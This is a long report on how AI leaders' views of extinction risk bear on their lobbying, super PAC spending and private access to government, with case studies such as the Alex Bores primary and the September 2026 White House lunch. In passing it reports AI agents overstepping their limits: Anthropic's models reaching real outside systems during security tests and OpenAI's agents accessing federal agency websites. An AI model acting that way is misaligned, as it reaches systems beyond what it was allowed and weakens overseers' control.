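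Lawsuits have made a few internal decisions public. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Musk's case that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that she did not believe him, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Murati now runs another AI company, but she had no obvious reason to invent the episode. If her account is right, a chief executive tried to weaken a safeguard at a point where a leader's dangerous belief could do harm. Nothing in the reported testimony suggests that Altman held such a belief, and a company rushing to beat its competitors has an ordinary reason to skip a review.

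Cautious decisions are just as hard to attribute to a fear of extinction. In October 2026 Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable, Herbst reports. Its models had reached real outside systems during security tests. The company's leaders fear worse outcomes, but the incidents and the prospect of lawsuits from the systems' owners would have been reason enough to cut off access.

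Some companies have also written rules that one would not expect from leaders who wanted AI to take over. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under it, the model should put not undermining appropriate human oversight ahead of its other ethical aims. Anthropic's reason is that a model may fail to detect flaws in its own values. According to THE Journal, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September that ranks human control above a model's capability and autonomy and requires models to accept shutdown.

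These documents are better evidence than a speech, particularly where a company trains its models on them. But they constrain only the models, so an executive could train a model to obey humans and still release it recklessly. Anthropic's rule applies to the current phase of AI development, so it doesn't rule out a later handover. Microsoft had not yet used its draft code in training when it published it.

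SpaceX's stated mission is easier to fit to either view. It includes making life multiplanetary and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars" (Fortune, 2026). Because the phrase doesn't specify whose consciousness, Daniel Faggella could adopt it, and so could someone who wants human families on Mars, which is what most people have taken Musk to mean.

### Fear, marketing and profit

Many critics think the people who warn of extinction don't mean it. One charge is that the warnings are advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful and therefore worth buying or investing in. Another is that the companies want to frighten governments into rules that only large firms can afford. Some critics on the left add that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. Politicians on the right, including Ted Cruz and JD Vance, have made similar accusations.

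Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter, tested the charge that technology leaders warn of extinction because fear is good for business. If that were true, the heads of the richest technology companies should be the most eager to give warnings. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies at the end of 2024 were technology firms, and Lovely found that almost all their leaders dismissed the danger or avoided the subject. Altman had voiced his fears before OpenAI existed and played them down as it approached profitability. Companies that supposedly wanted regulation also opposed it in California. An employee of one frontier developer told Lovely that they had discussed extinction privately with "basically everyone relevant" and that the concern was usually genuine.

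Vishal Maini, a former Google DeepMind employee, said in an interview that when he joined, the company forbade staff at every level to talk about extinction in public. The interviewer was Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities. Palisade openly agrees that the companies are gambling with people's lives, so its choice of interviewees is weak evidence of how common such fears are. But if Maini remembers correctly, the ban is the opposite of what we would expect if talk of extinction were marketing, as Herbst points out.

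Lovely's evidence is convincing about the largest companies but less so about start-ups. Microsoft and Amazon had customers long before they built chatbots, whereas the young OpenAI needed to persuade investors and scarce researchers that its work was the most important in the world. Talk of extinction could have helped it do that. A cynic can also say that Altman dropped the warnings once they had served their purpose. But that doesn't explain as well why he returned to the subject in September 2026, when he led an enormous company that already had plenty of attention.

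It is not clear that the warnings hurt a company much, either. Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its chief executive had spent the autumn calling for a slowdown. Investors still bought a record $81.3 billion of its shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They may have liked the candour or not believed the warnings. Mowshowitz thinks that the prospectus badly understates the danger and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company, which suggests that its lawyers, at least, did not expect talk of extinction to attract investors.

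Successionists may instead be using their belief as an excuse. If *The Memetics of AI Successionism* is right that the belief relieves the discomfort of building something dangerous, someone may first decide to build powerful AI, perhaps for money or out of curiosity, and only later come to think that it would be fine for AI to replace humans. In that case, losing the belief would not change what the company does.

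Critics of the essay object that this kind of explanation can be used against any belief. Someone could equally say that people fear extinction because they enjoy knowing a terrible secret. The essayist replies that questions about ultimate value are so difficult that people can find a profound-sounding argument for almost any answer, and will tend to choose an answer that suits them. This is plausible for engineers who took up successionism after they started building AI, but less so for Hans Moravec, who was writing about machine descendants in the 1980s, before frontier developers existed.

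Musk's public statements come in the order the theory predicts. Between his gloomy bootloader post of 2014 and his cheerful one of 2026, he founded two AI companies. This order doesn't show whether he was soothing himself or changed his forecast after seeing ten years of progress.

A leader's beliefs and the pursuit of profit usually lead to the same decision. A frightened leader builds AI before someone worse does, a successionist builds it to create humanity's successor, and a leader with no opinion on extinction or succession builds it because customers will pay. Cases where belief and profit conflict help show which has more influence.

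Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic before any of his shares vested is one such case, although he was an employee and did not run the company. The case of Anthropic's founders is more ambiguous. According to Lichtenberg, each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which is evidence against greed as the main motive. But the special share lets them keep their say over the controlling vote even if they give away 98%. Promising to give away most of the money while keeping control is what one would expect of people who sincerely believe that control is safest with them.

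Musk's dealings with Anthropic are harder to reconcile with his stated views. He has attacked Claude in public, and IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) takes its headline from the dispute. Yet SpaceX rents Anthropic the computing power it needs to train and run its models. The contract was worth $1.25 billion a month in May 2026, according to Axios, and by November the companies' agreements were worth up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX. If Musk thinks Anthropic is building a misanthropic AI, his company is supplying the computing power to build it. Anthropic, meanwhile, is funding a competitor in a race that its chief executive wants to slow down.

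## Lobbying and election spending

AI companies and their leaders spend money on politics mainly by paying lobbyists to persuade officials and by funding advertisements to influence elections. US law requires public reports on both, so this spending is the best-documented part of how leaders' beliefs affect policy. The reports show who paid much more clearly than what the money achieved.

### What lobbying reports record

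Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbying firms and organisations with their own lobbyists file quarterly reports. Each report lists the amount of money involved, the lobbyists' names, the topics or bills they worked on, and the chambers of Congress or agencies they contacted. Filers don't have to disclose which officials the lobbyists met or which side they took. The law also counts people as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client, so a chief executive who visits the president a few times a year will not appear in the reports.

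*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), written for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter AI rules, uses these reports to count AI lobbyists. It found that 3,570 people reported working on AI in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. The count includes people who lobbied on data centres and self-driving vehicles, but nine in ten were included because their reports mentioned AI itself. Someone who raised AI once for a hospital group counts the same as someone who lobbies only on AI. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, ahead of Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51.

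Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their count of lobbyists can't establish that, because companies also hire lobbyists when they expect Congress to act. The rise began in 2023, just after ChatGPT made Congress care about AI.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Firms don't have to divide a fee between subjects, so if a client paid $100,000 for help with taxes, trade and AI, the total may include the whole sum. But the estimate excludes the reports that companies file for themselves, so it omits the cost of in-house lobbyists, as well as advice from firms that haven't registered to lobby for a client. Some of the money came from opponents of the AI companies. The Recording Industry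 Association of America, which wants to protect musicians' copyright, paid lobbyists more than $1 million, about as much as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid to outside firms.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures relayed in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic alone spent more than the chipmaker Nvidia in the second quarter. These totals cover each company's federal lobbying on all issues.

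POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes a further spike in lobbying spending in the third quarter, as the prospect of regulation grew. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm. That is slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic together had spent in the previous six months. These two developers, whose leaders talk most about catastrophe, still lobby on a fairly small scale, though their lobbying is growing quickly.

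These figures cannot be added together. Public Citizen counted people, while Bloomberg Government counted fees. A company's own total normally includes its payments to outside firms, so adding it to the $130 million would count some money twice. It would also combine spending for opposite purposes. Anthropic, for instance, wants tighter controls on exports of AI chips, while Nvidia, which sells them, has campaigned against such controls.

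Organisations on the European Union's transparency register estimate what they spend in a year on influencing all the EU institutions, usually as a range. In October 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, used the register to estimate that the digital industry spends €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta spent the most, at €10 million. These sums cover lobbying on privacy, competition and online content as well as AI, and the AI share can't be calculated because organisations don't break their spending down by subject.

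### How super PACs work

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Court decisions in 2010 made super PACs possible. Ordinary PACs can give to candidates but face tight limits. Anthropic set up an ordinary PAC in April 2026, and each employee may contribute up to $5,000 a year to it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave $12.5 million to a super PAC on a single day in September 2025.

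Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can be a non-profit that keeps its own donors secret. This is usually a 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code. A 501(c)(4) may lobby, run advertisements about issues, and spend some of its money on elections as long as that is not its main purpose.

A super PAC's advertisements don't have to mention the subject its donors care about. A group that wants lighter AI regulation can attack a candidate over immigration if its pollsters think that will work better.

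### Who paid, and what they wanted

The largest AI political network is Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. It wants a single federal framework for AI that would preempt stricter state laws. It supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission, and has an affiliated non-profit that doesn't disclose its donors. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a spending tracker run by the writer Molly White, lists $80.8 million in donations to the network and $37.6 million in spending across 50 races.

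Most of that came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them, from their own money and not OpenAI's. Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, relays a report that Brockman also cancelled another planned gift of $25 million.

The disclosures don't always show where the money went next. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations and that a watchdog group alleges this broke federal disclosure rules. The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

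Meta put $65 million into four super PACs of its own, its biggest election investment so far, and concentrated on states that were considering AI laws or limits on data centres. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, lists one committee each for Texas, Illinois and California, and a national one, the American Technology Excellence Project. Meta took back $25 million in July and August 2026. Anastasakos reports that a spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them.

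The main network in favour of regulation is built around Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that two former members of Congress founded in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. The founders are Brad Carson, the Democrat who argued against the successionists at their New York symposium, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Like Leading the Future, the network has a super PAC for each party, plus a bipartisan one. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so the two networks were about equally well funded.

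Anthropic supplied a large part of this money. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a gift of $20 million, saying that "vast resources" had gone to organisations that opposed AI safeguards. It supported transparency rules for the most powerful models and opposed preempting state laws unless Congress enacted stronger protections. In July, Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and called for stronger regulation, saying that governments should eventually be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophic harm.

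The July announcement says that neither donation may be used to influence the election of any candidate. The February announcement described the gift as support for public education without mentioning this restriction. Even a strict ban would leave Anthropic with some indirect influence on elections, because a group that receives $40 million for education can spend more of its other money on campaigns. How much difference this made is unclear. Carson told the Associated Press that the organisation had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything.

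### What the donors think about extinction

Several of the biggest donors have said in public what they think of the risk that AI poses to humanity.

| Donor | Money | View of the risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | $25 million to Leading the Future | A category error to think AI will want to kill anyone | His own essay, 2023 |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | $25 million to Leading the Future, with his wife | Existential risk is possible | A post he co-wrote, 2023 |
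| Meta, under Mark Zuckerberg | $65 million to its own committees, of which it took back $25 million | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid | Zuckerberg's own words, 2016 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | $1 million to Public First | A 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | His own words, 2025 |
| Anthropic | $40 million to Public First Action, not for elections | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Its prospectus, 2026 |

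Amodei's personal gift appears in campaign records that Sledge (2026) examined for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. With one exception, the people in the table who dismiss the danger paid to prevent strict rules, while those who fear it paid to support them.

Brockman is the exception. In May 2023 he, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence*, published on OpenAI's website, that the possibility of existential risk meant the world could not simply react to events. They proposed an international authority to inspect the most advanced AI projects. Two years later Brockman was one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, a network that opposes strict regulation. His views on extinction would not have predicted which side he funded. He may think that only national or international rules can deal with superintelligence and that fifty state laws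 would get in the way, which is close to the network's stated position. He may also have changed his mind, or he may be protecting a company in which he has a large stake.

The other donors' views match their interests. Andreessen's firm, an investor in OpenAI, might earn less under strict rules. Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer, so rules that force its rivals to be equally careful could help it. Anthropic says effective rules would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. That may be true, but a company can accept scrutiny if its competitors get more. Only the Brockman donation goes against a stated fear, and none of the five entries shows anyone paying for a policy that plainly hurt them.

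Nobody in the table has said that human extinction would be acceptable, not even Andreessen, who has praised e/acc thinkers. The visible money in the 2026 elections came from people who fear that AI could be disastrous and people who think that fear is foolish, and successionism played no visible part.

### The campaign over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a former computer engineer and member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that makes large AI developers report on their safeguards against catastrophic harm. In November 2025, Leading the Future announced that its first target would be Bores, who was running for Congress in a wealthy, heavily Democratic part of Manhattan. The Democratic primary, which would in effect decide the seat, was seven months away.

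Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, paid for the advertisements. Some attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose customers include the US immigration authorities. Bores said he had left the company because of that work. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale is a donor to Leading the Future.

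Leading the Future opposed the original RAISE Act but accepted the weaker version that became law. It still described Bores's views as extreme. It said it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead.

Groups partly funded by Anthropic then began spending to help Bores. By 17 June, six days before the vote, they had spent more than $10 million, while Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million to support Bores. He didn't mention extinction, and said he was responding to "OpenAI’s threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation. OpenAI's president and investors had funded the campaign against Bores, but the company itself had not.

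Each side accused the other of buying the seat. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, said that Anthropic and its investors were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Jack Schlossberg, another candidate, told Bores he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores replied that the contest was between two ideologies, not two companies. Both descriptions are partly true. Anthropic and OpenAI's backers had commercial reasons to want different laws, but Carson's group existed before Anthropic gave it money, and Bores had written his bill before either network existed.

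Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly. According to the tracker and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The side that spent nearly twice as much lost, so greater spending alone did not decide the race. The attacks may have caused his defeat, but he faced several strong opponents and might have lost without them.

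The result did little to advance Leading the Future's policy goals, since Lasher had also supported the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety. Carson said before the vote that his side would "win either way". Bores told The Intercept afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Leading the Future may have spent against Bores to influence other politicians. Its model is Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. Sledge describes the method as amassing a huge fund, punishing a few opponents and rewarding friends in both parties. If a state legislator in Ohio decides not to sponsor an AI bill because of what happened to Bores, the campaign will have worked, but spending reports won't record that effect. Bores warned about this. The tracker's figures suggest that he was important as an example, because nearly all the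 money the network spent opposing candidates was spent against him. Its other spending supported candidates it liked.

### The results in November

After the primary, both networks became more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores, but Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Campaign finance experts told him the PACs had noticed how unpopular AI and its data centres had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

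AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle. The most the industry spent in a competitive general election was about $5 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races also lost, probably as much because of the Republicans' bad year as because of AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

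Commentators often discuss the crypto and AI super PACs together, and their combined spending was about $250 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with results by the morning after the vote, and the side these PACs supported had lost nine of them. However, Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, accounted for more than half of the spending, so these results are better evidence about crypto spending than about AI spending.

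Fairshake reported that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. A PAC can achieve almost any success rate by giving small sums to candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) sorted the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, little better than chance.

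Money spent on safe seats may still influence how members of Congress later behave. A member who wins by thirty points didn't need the help, but may remember who provided it and notice that the same donors could fund an opponent next time. The election result is not evidence of whether the money had this effect.

### What political money buys

Political scientists have studied these questions for decades, mostly in other industries, and have found weaker effects on elections than most people expect. Candidates with more money tend to win, but donors prefer likely winners, so the money may not be why they win. Steven Levitt addressed this problem in a 1994 paper by comparing congressional elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. The candidates' qualities stayed much the same while their spending changed. Levitt found that the extra spending had an extremely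 small effect on the vote.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reached a similar conclusion in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), which combined 49 field experiments. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Most voters already know which party they prefer. Persuasion can work in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party and voters know less about them. By this evidence, it was sensible for Leading the Future to oppose Bores in a primary and for Public First to respond there.

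The evidence that donations change legislators' votes is also weak. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about forty studies in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In about three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect on votes in Congress or appeared to move them against the donor's wishes. Many of those studies examined ordinary PAC contributions, which are far smaller than the $25 million that Andreessen gave. They also looked only at recorded votes, so they would miss cases where a donor persuaded a committee not to hold a vote.

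Donations seem to improve access to senior officials. In an experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. When the request described the supporters as donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend. The experiment did not test whether anyone changed position afterwards.

The most thorough study of lobbying is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), in which Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington. The side with more money was only slightly more likely to win, partly because rich and poor groups often end up on the same side, as Anthropic and small consumer groups have on some AI bills. Lobbying can still be a good investment when its effect is small. In a 2016 study of energy legislation, Karam Kang estimated that lobbying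 barely changed a policy's chance of becoming law, yet returned more than twice what companies had spent, because the policies were worth so much to them. Likewise, a few million dollars of lobbying can pay off for an AI company that could lose billions under a new rule, even if the lobbying changes the odds only slightly.

Baumgartner and colleagues also found that about six in ten issues had produced no change in policy after four years. Groups that want Congress to do nothing therefore start with a large advantage and may win without influencing anybody. This helps AI companies that oppose federal safety rules, but it hurts Leading the Future's main project of overriding state AI laws, which Congress can do only by passing a law.

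## Personal access to government

Lobbying reports don't cover a chief executive's lunch with the president, a government job for someone from the industry, or a salary that a donor pays to a senator's adviser. All three cost far less than a super PAC and leave far fewer records.

| Route | What the technologist or donor supplies | What the official gets | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
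| Meetings | Forecasts, investment pledges, a signature on an agreement | Advice from people who know the technology, and something to announce | Whatever either side chooses to publish |
| Government posts | Time, contacts and knowledge of the industry | A specialist who would rarely choose a civil service career | Some financial disclosures and ethics waivers |
| Funded staff and research | Salaries and grants | Expert help at no cost to the office | Lists of grants and fellows, but seldom the advice itself |

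### The White House lunch of 29 September 2026

Dario Amodei saw the president before the other executives did. *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Washington Post report that the two had a late dinner on Sunday 27 September, their first one-on-one meeting. Trump had spent weeks dismissing Amodei's call for a slowdown. Hours before the dinner, he described his position as "Let's go and let's win", according to *Let’s go and let’s win* (Constantin, 2026). *Trump to Meet AI Leaders as Amodei, Altman Call for Slower Development* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that Amodei declined to discuss the dinner afterwards.

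Two days later, 31 guests came to lunch at the White House. AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) lists Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg, Satya Nadella, Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang and Amodei among them. Greg Brockman represented OpenAI, which had disclosed the previous weekend that its agents had accessed the websites of three federal agencies. Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and House Speaker Mike Johnson also attended, according to Kinnard's *'We can't stifle it'* (2026). Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left.

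Press accounts describe what the executives signed but not what each asked for, so their public positions that month are the best guide. Amodei wanted the leading companies to slow down and accept independent evaluation, and Sam Altman supported him. Musk also wanted to give safety measures time to catch up. Huang and Zuckerberg played down the danger of runaway AI and said each company was responsible for the safety of its own products.

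Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Brockman signed for OpenAI. Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an independent outside auditor to check that the controls worked, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that some of the companies were already doing parts of it or had promised to. The commitment itself says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

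Amodei and Altman therefore got a version of independent evaluation, on paper, but Amodei did not get his slowdown. On the day of the lunch Trump said "I will never stifle the growth" of the technology, and Amodei told reporters afterwards that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The agreement is closest to what Huang and Zuckerberg had been saying, but Trump had wanted the same thing all along, so it doesn't show that they persuaded him. Amodei had dinner with Trump on Sunday and still did not get a slowdown on Tuesday, which suggests that private access to the president is not enough to pass on a belief about extinction.

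Trump had also promised to name someone to oversee the agreement after consulting the industry. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members also include Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its job includes talking to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*), though the companies had met the president before he set it up.

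An earlier dinner shows more plainly what the two sides trade. In September 2025 Trump asked technology executives, one after another, how much they would invest in the United States, Deseret News (2025) reported. He told them that his administration was making it "easy" to get electricity and permits for data centres, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech bosses court favour with Trumps at White House dinner* (2025). Several of the executives had given millions of dollars to his inauguration. Such an exchange doesn't need to involve extinction, because technology leaders want permits whether or not they think AI will kill everyone.

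No law makes the White House publish a list of its visitors. The Obama administration released visitor logs voluntarily, Trump's first administration stopped, and Biden's resumed. In *All the President's Friends* (2020), the economists Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang matched the logs from 2009 to 2015 with company records and found that share prices tended to rise after an executive met a senior policymaker. Companies also seemed to win more government contracts afterwards. Well-connected companies may have been doing well anyway, but that would not easily explain why their shares fell more than those of similar companies when Trump's election in 2016 cut off their access.

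AI companies sometimes see government documents that the public can't. *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework* (Schwartz and Palazzolo) reported that in August 2026 the White House invited staff from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to review its finished framework for testing models before release. The White House then declined to publish the framework, *‘Baffling’* (Forlini, 2026) reported. Consulting the companies was sensible because a voluntary framework needs their agreement, but keeping the result secret meant that nobody else could check what they had agreed to.

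### Downing Street in 2023

The British case looks much more like successful persuasion. On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis in Downing Street. The government published a joint statement the same day, which named all three and listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. The Guardian reported that Number 10 had never acknowledged such a risk before. Two weeks later, on a visit to Washington, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. Soon afterwards he said the three men's companies had promised to give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research.

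Two months before the meeting, Sunak's government had published a white paper promising a "pro-innovation" approach with no new AI regulator. Both the three executives and other events that spring could have changed his mind. Thousands of people signed an open letter in March asking for a pause in training the largest models, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the beginning of May to speak freely about the danger. Sunak had also announced £100 million for an expert taskforce on AI a month before the meeting, so he was clearly interested already, which may be why he invited the executives.

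In a speech in October, just before the summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. He said that humanity might lose control of AI completely in the most unlikely and extreme cases, but that experts disagreed and people did not need to lose sleep over it yet.

Trump and Sunak both met company heads in private and announced voluntary commitments soon afterwards. So did President Biden, whose White House secured promises from seven companies in July 2023, according to the Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023). The executives in London apparently talked about catastrophe with Sunak, who wanted Britain to lead on the subject. Some of them also talked about it with Trump, who thought caution would let China win. Since they had access to both leaders, the difference in results probably owes more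 to the politicians than to access.

British ministers must publish quarterly lists of their meetings with outside organisations, so the dates and names would have become public even without a joint statement. The lists usually give the purpose of a meeting in a few words and do not record who asked for what.

In October 2025, more than a year after he left office, Sunak became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. The committee that vets former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for either company, and he said he would give the pay to charity. Nothing suggests that anyone in 2023 promised him a job. But officials can see where their predecessors go to work, and may treat possible employers more favourably as a result.

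### Technologists in government posts

An appointee can influence policy without first having to persuade an official. David Sacks became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency at the start of 2025. He helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan and campaigned for a federal rule to preempt state AI laws. Sacks thought rich donors had manufactured the fear of extinction, so a White House official now held that view without a technology leader having to persuade him of it.

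Sacks was a "special government employee", a category for temporary staff who work no more than 130 days a year and can keep their outside jobs. US criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the government can waive this rule if it considers the financial interest too small to affect their judgement. The White House gave Sacks two waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. According to the first, he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related investments, at least $85 million of it his. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments he still held, of which at least 449 had some connection to AI. His spokeswoman said the claim of a conflict of interest was false and that he had followed the rules.

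The public waivers show that Sacks could gain from light regulation, but they can't show that he favoured it for that reason, since he had the same political opinions before he took the job. AFP already described him as Trump's "former AI czar" in its report on the September lunch, and NPR gave the title to Clayton the following week (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Sacks has kept his access, though. AFP said that he and Huang were advising Trump, and a photograph of the event shows him among the people standing around the president.

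Musk also became a special government employee in 2025, after spending more than $250 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans. He owned an AI company and had warned for years about the risk from superintelligence. For four months he led the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut federal staff and spending, and had an office in the White House complex and direct access to the president. The White House said that his financial disclosure would be confidential. He left at the end of May.

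Musk doesn't seem to have used his position to reduce the risk of human extinction, and he couldn't stop his rivals either. In January 2025, Trump and Altman announced Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of AI data centres, at the White House. Musk wrote on X that the companies didn't have the money. Trump dismissed this, telling reporters that Musk hated one of the people in the deal.

Access that depends on friendship with one man can be lost and regained quickly. Musk and Trump later quarrelled in public, and *Bill Gates, Tim Cook, Mark Zuckerberg got the invite* (Michelle Price, 2025) reported that Musk was not on the guest list for the September 2025 dinner, although he said he had been invited and couldn't go. A year later he had the seat on Trump's left.

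Before entering politics, Vance worked for Mithril Capital, an investment firm that Peter Thiel co-founded, and later started his own firm, Narya, with money from Thiel, Marc Andreessen and others. Thiel gave $15 million to a super PAC that supported Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. As vice president, Vance spoke at a conference that Andreessen's firm hosted in March 2025.

The further claim that Vance takes his AI policy from Thiel or Andreessen is an inference. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, which Andreessen or most Republicans could have said that year. He has also disagreed with investors on matters they care about, such as when he praised Lina Khan, the Biden official who tried to break up large technology companies. Nothing he has said as a politician obviously resembles Thiel's hope for a transformed human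 body.

Less famous appointees may matter more for everyday decisions. Scott Kupor, one of the four officials leading the Super Intelligence Force, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he took over the federal personnel office. Others have moved from government to industry, such as Dean Ball, who was the main author of the AI Action Plan during a few months at the White House in 2025 and now works for OpenAI.

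### Paying for other people's advisers

In October 2023 Politico reported that a network of donors worried about AI catastrophe was paying for AI staff across Washington. The network centred on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics told Politico that the fellows were drawing attention away from present harms such as bias and towards rules that might suit leading developers with ties to the same donors.

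Horizon denied that it had an agenda. It says it takes no positions on policy, and that the office hosting a fellow decides what the fellow works on. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Horizon gives orders, but a donor who wants Congress to take extinction seriously can still do much to bring that about by funding capable people who already take it seriously. A fellow who writes the first draft of a senator's questions for a hearing has some influence over what the senator asks, even without instructions from the donor.

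Two months later the same Politico reporter found that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society. So the route is open both to people who fear extinction and to companies that want to sell software, and OpenAI could claim to belong to both groups. Successionists could use it too if they had the money and the inclination. Some think-tank staff have been to their meetings, but nobody has identified a fellowship that exists to promote their view.

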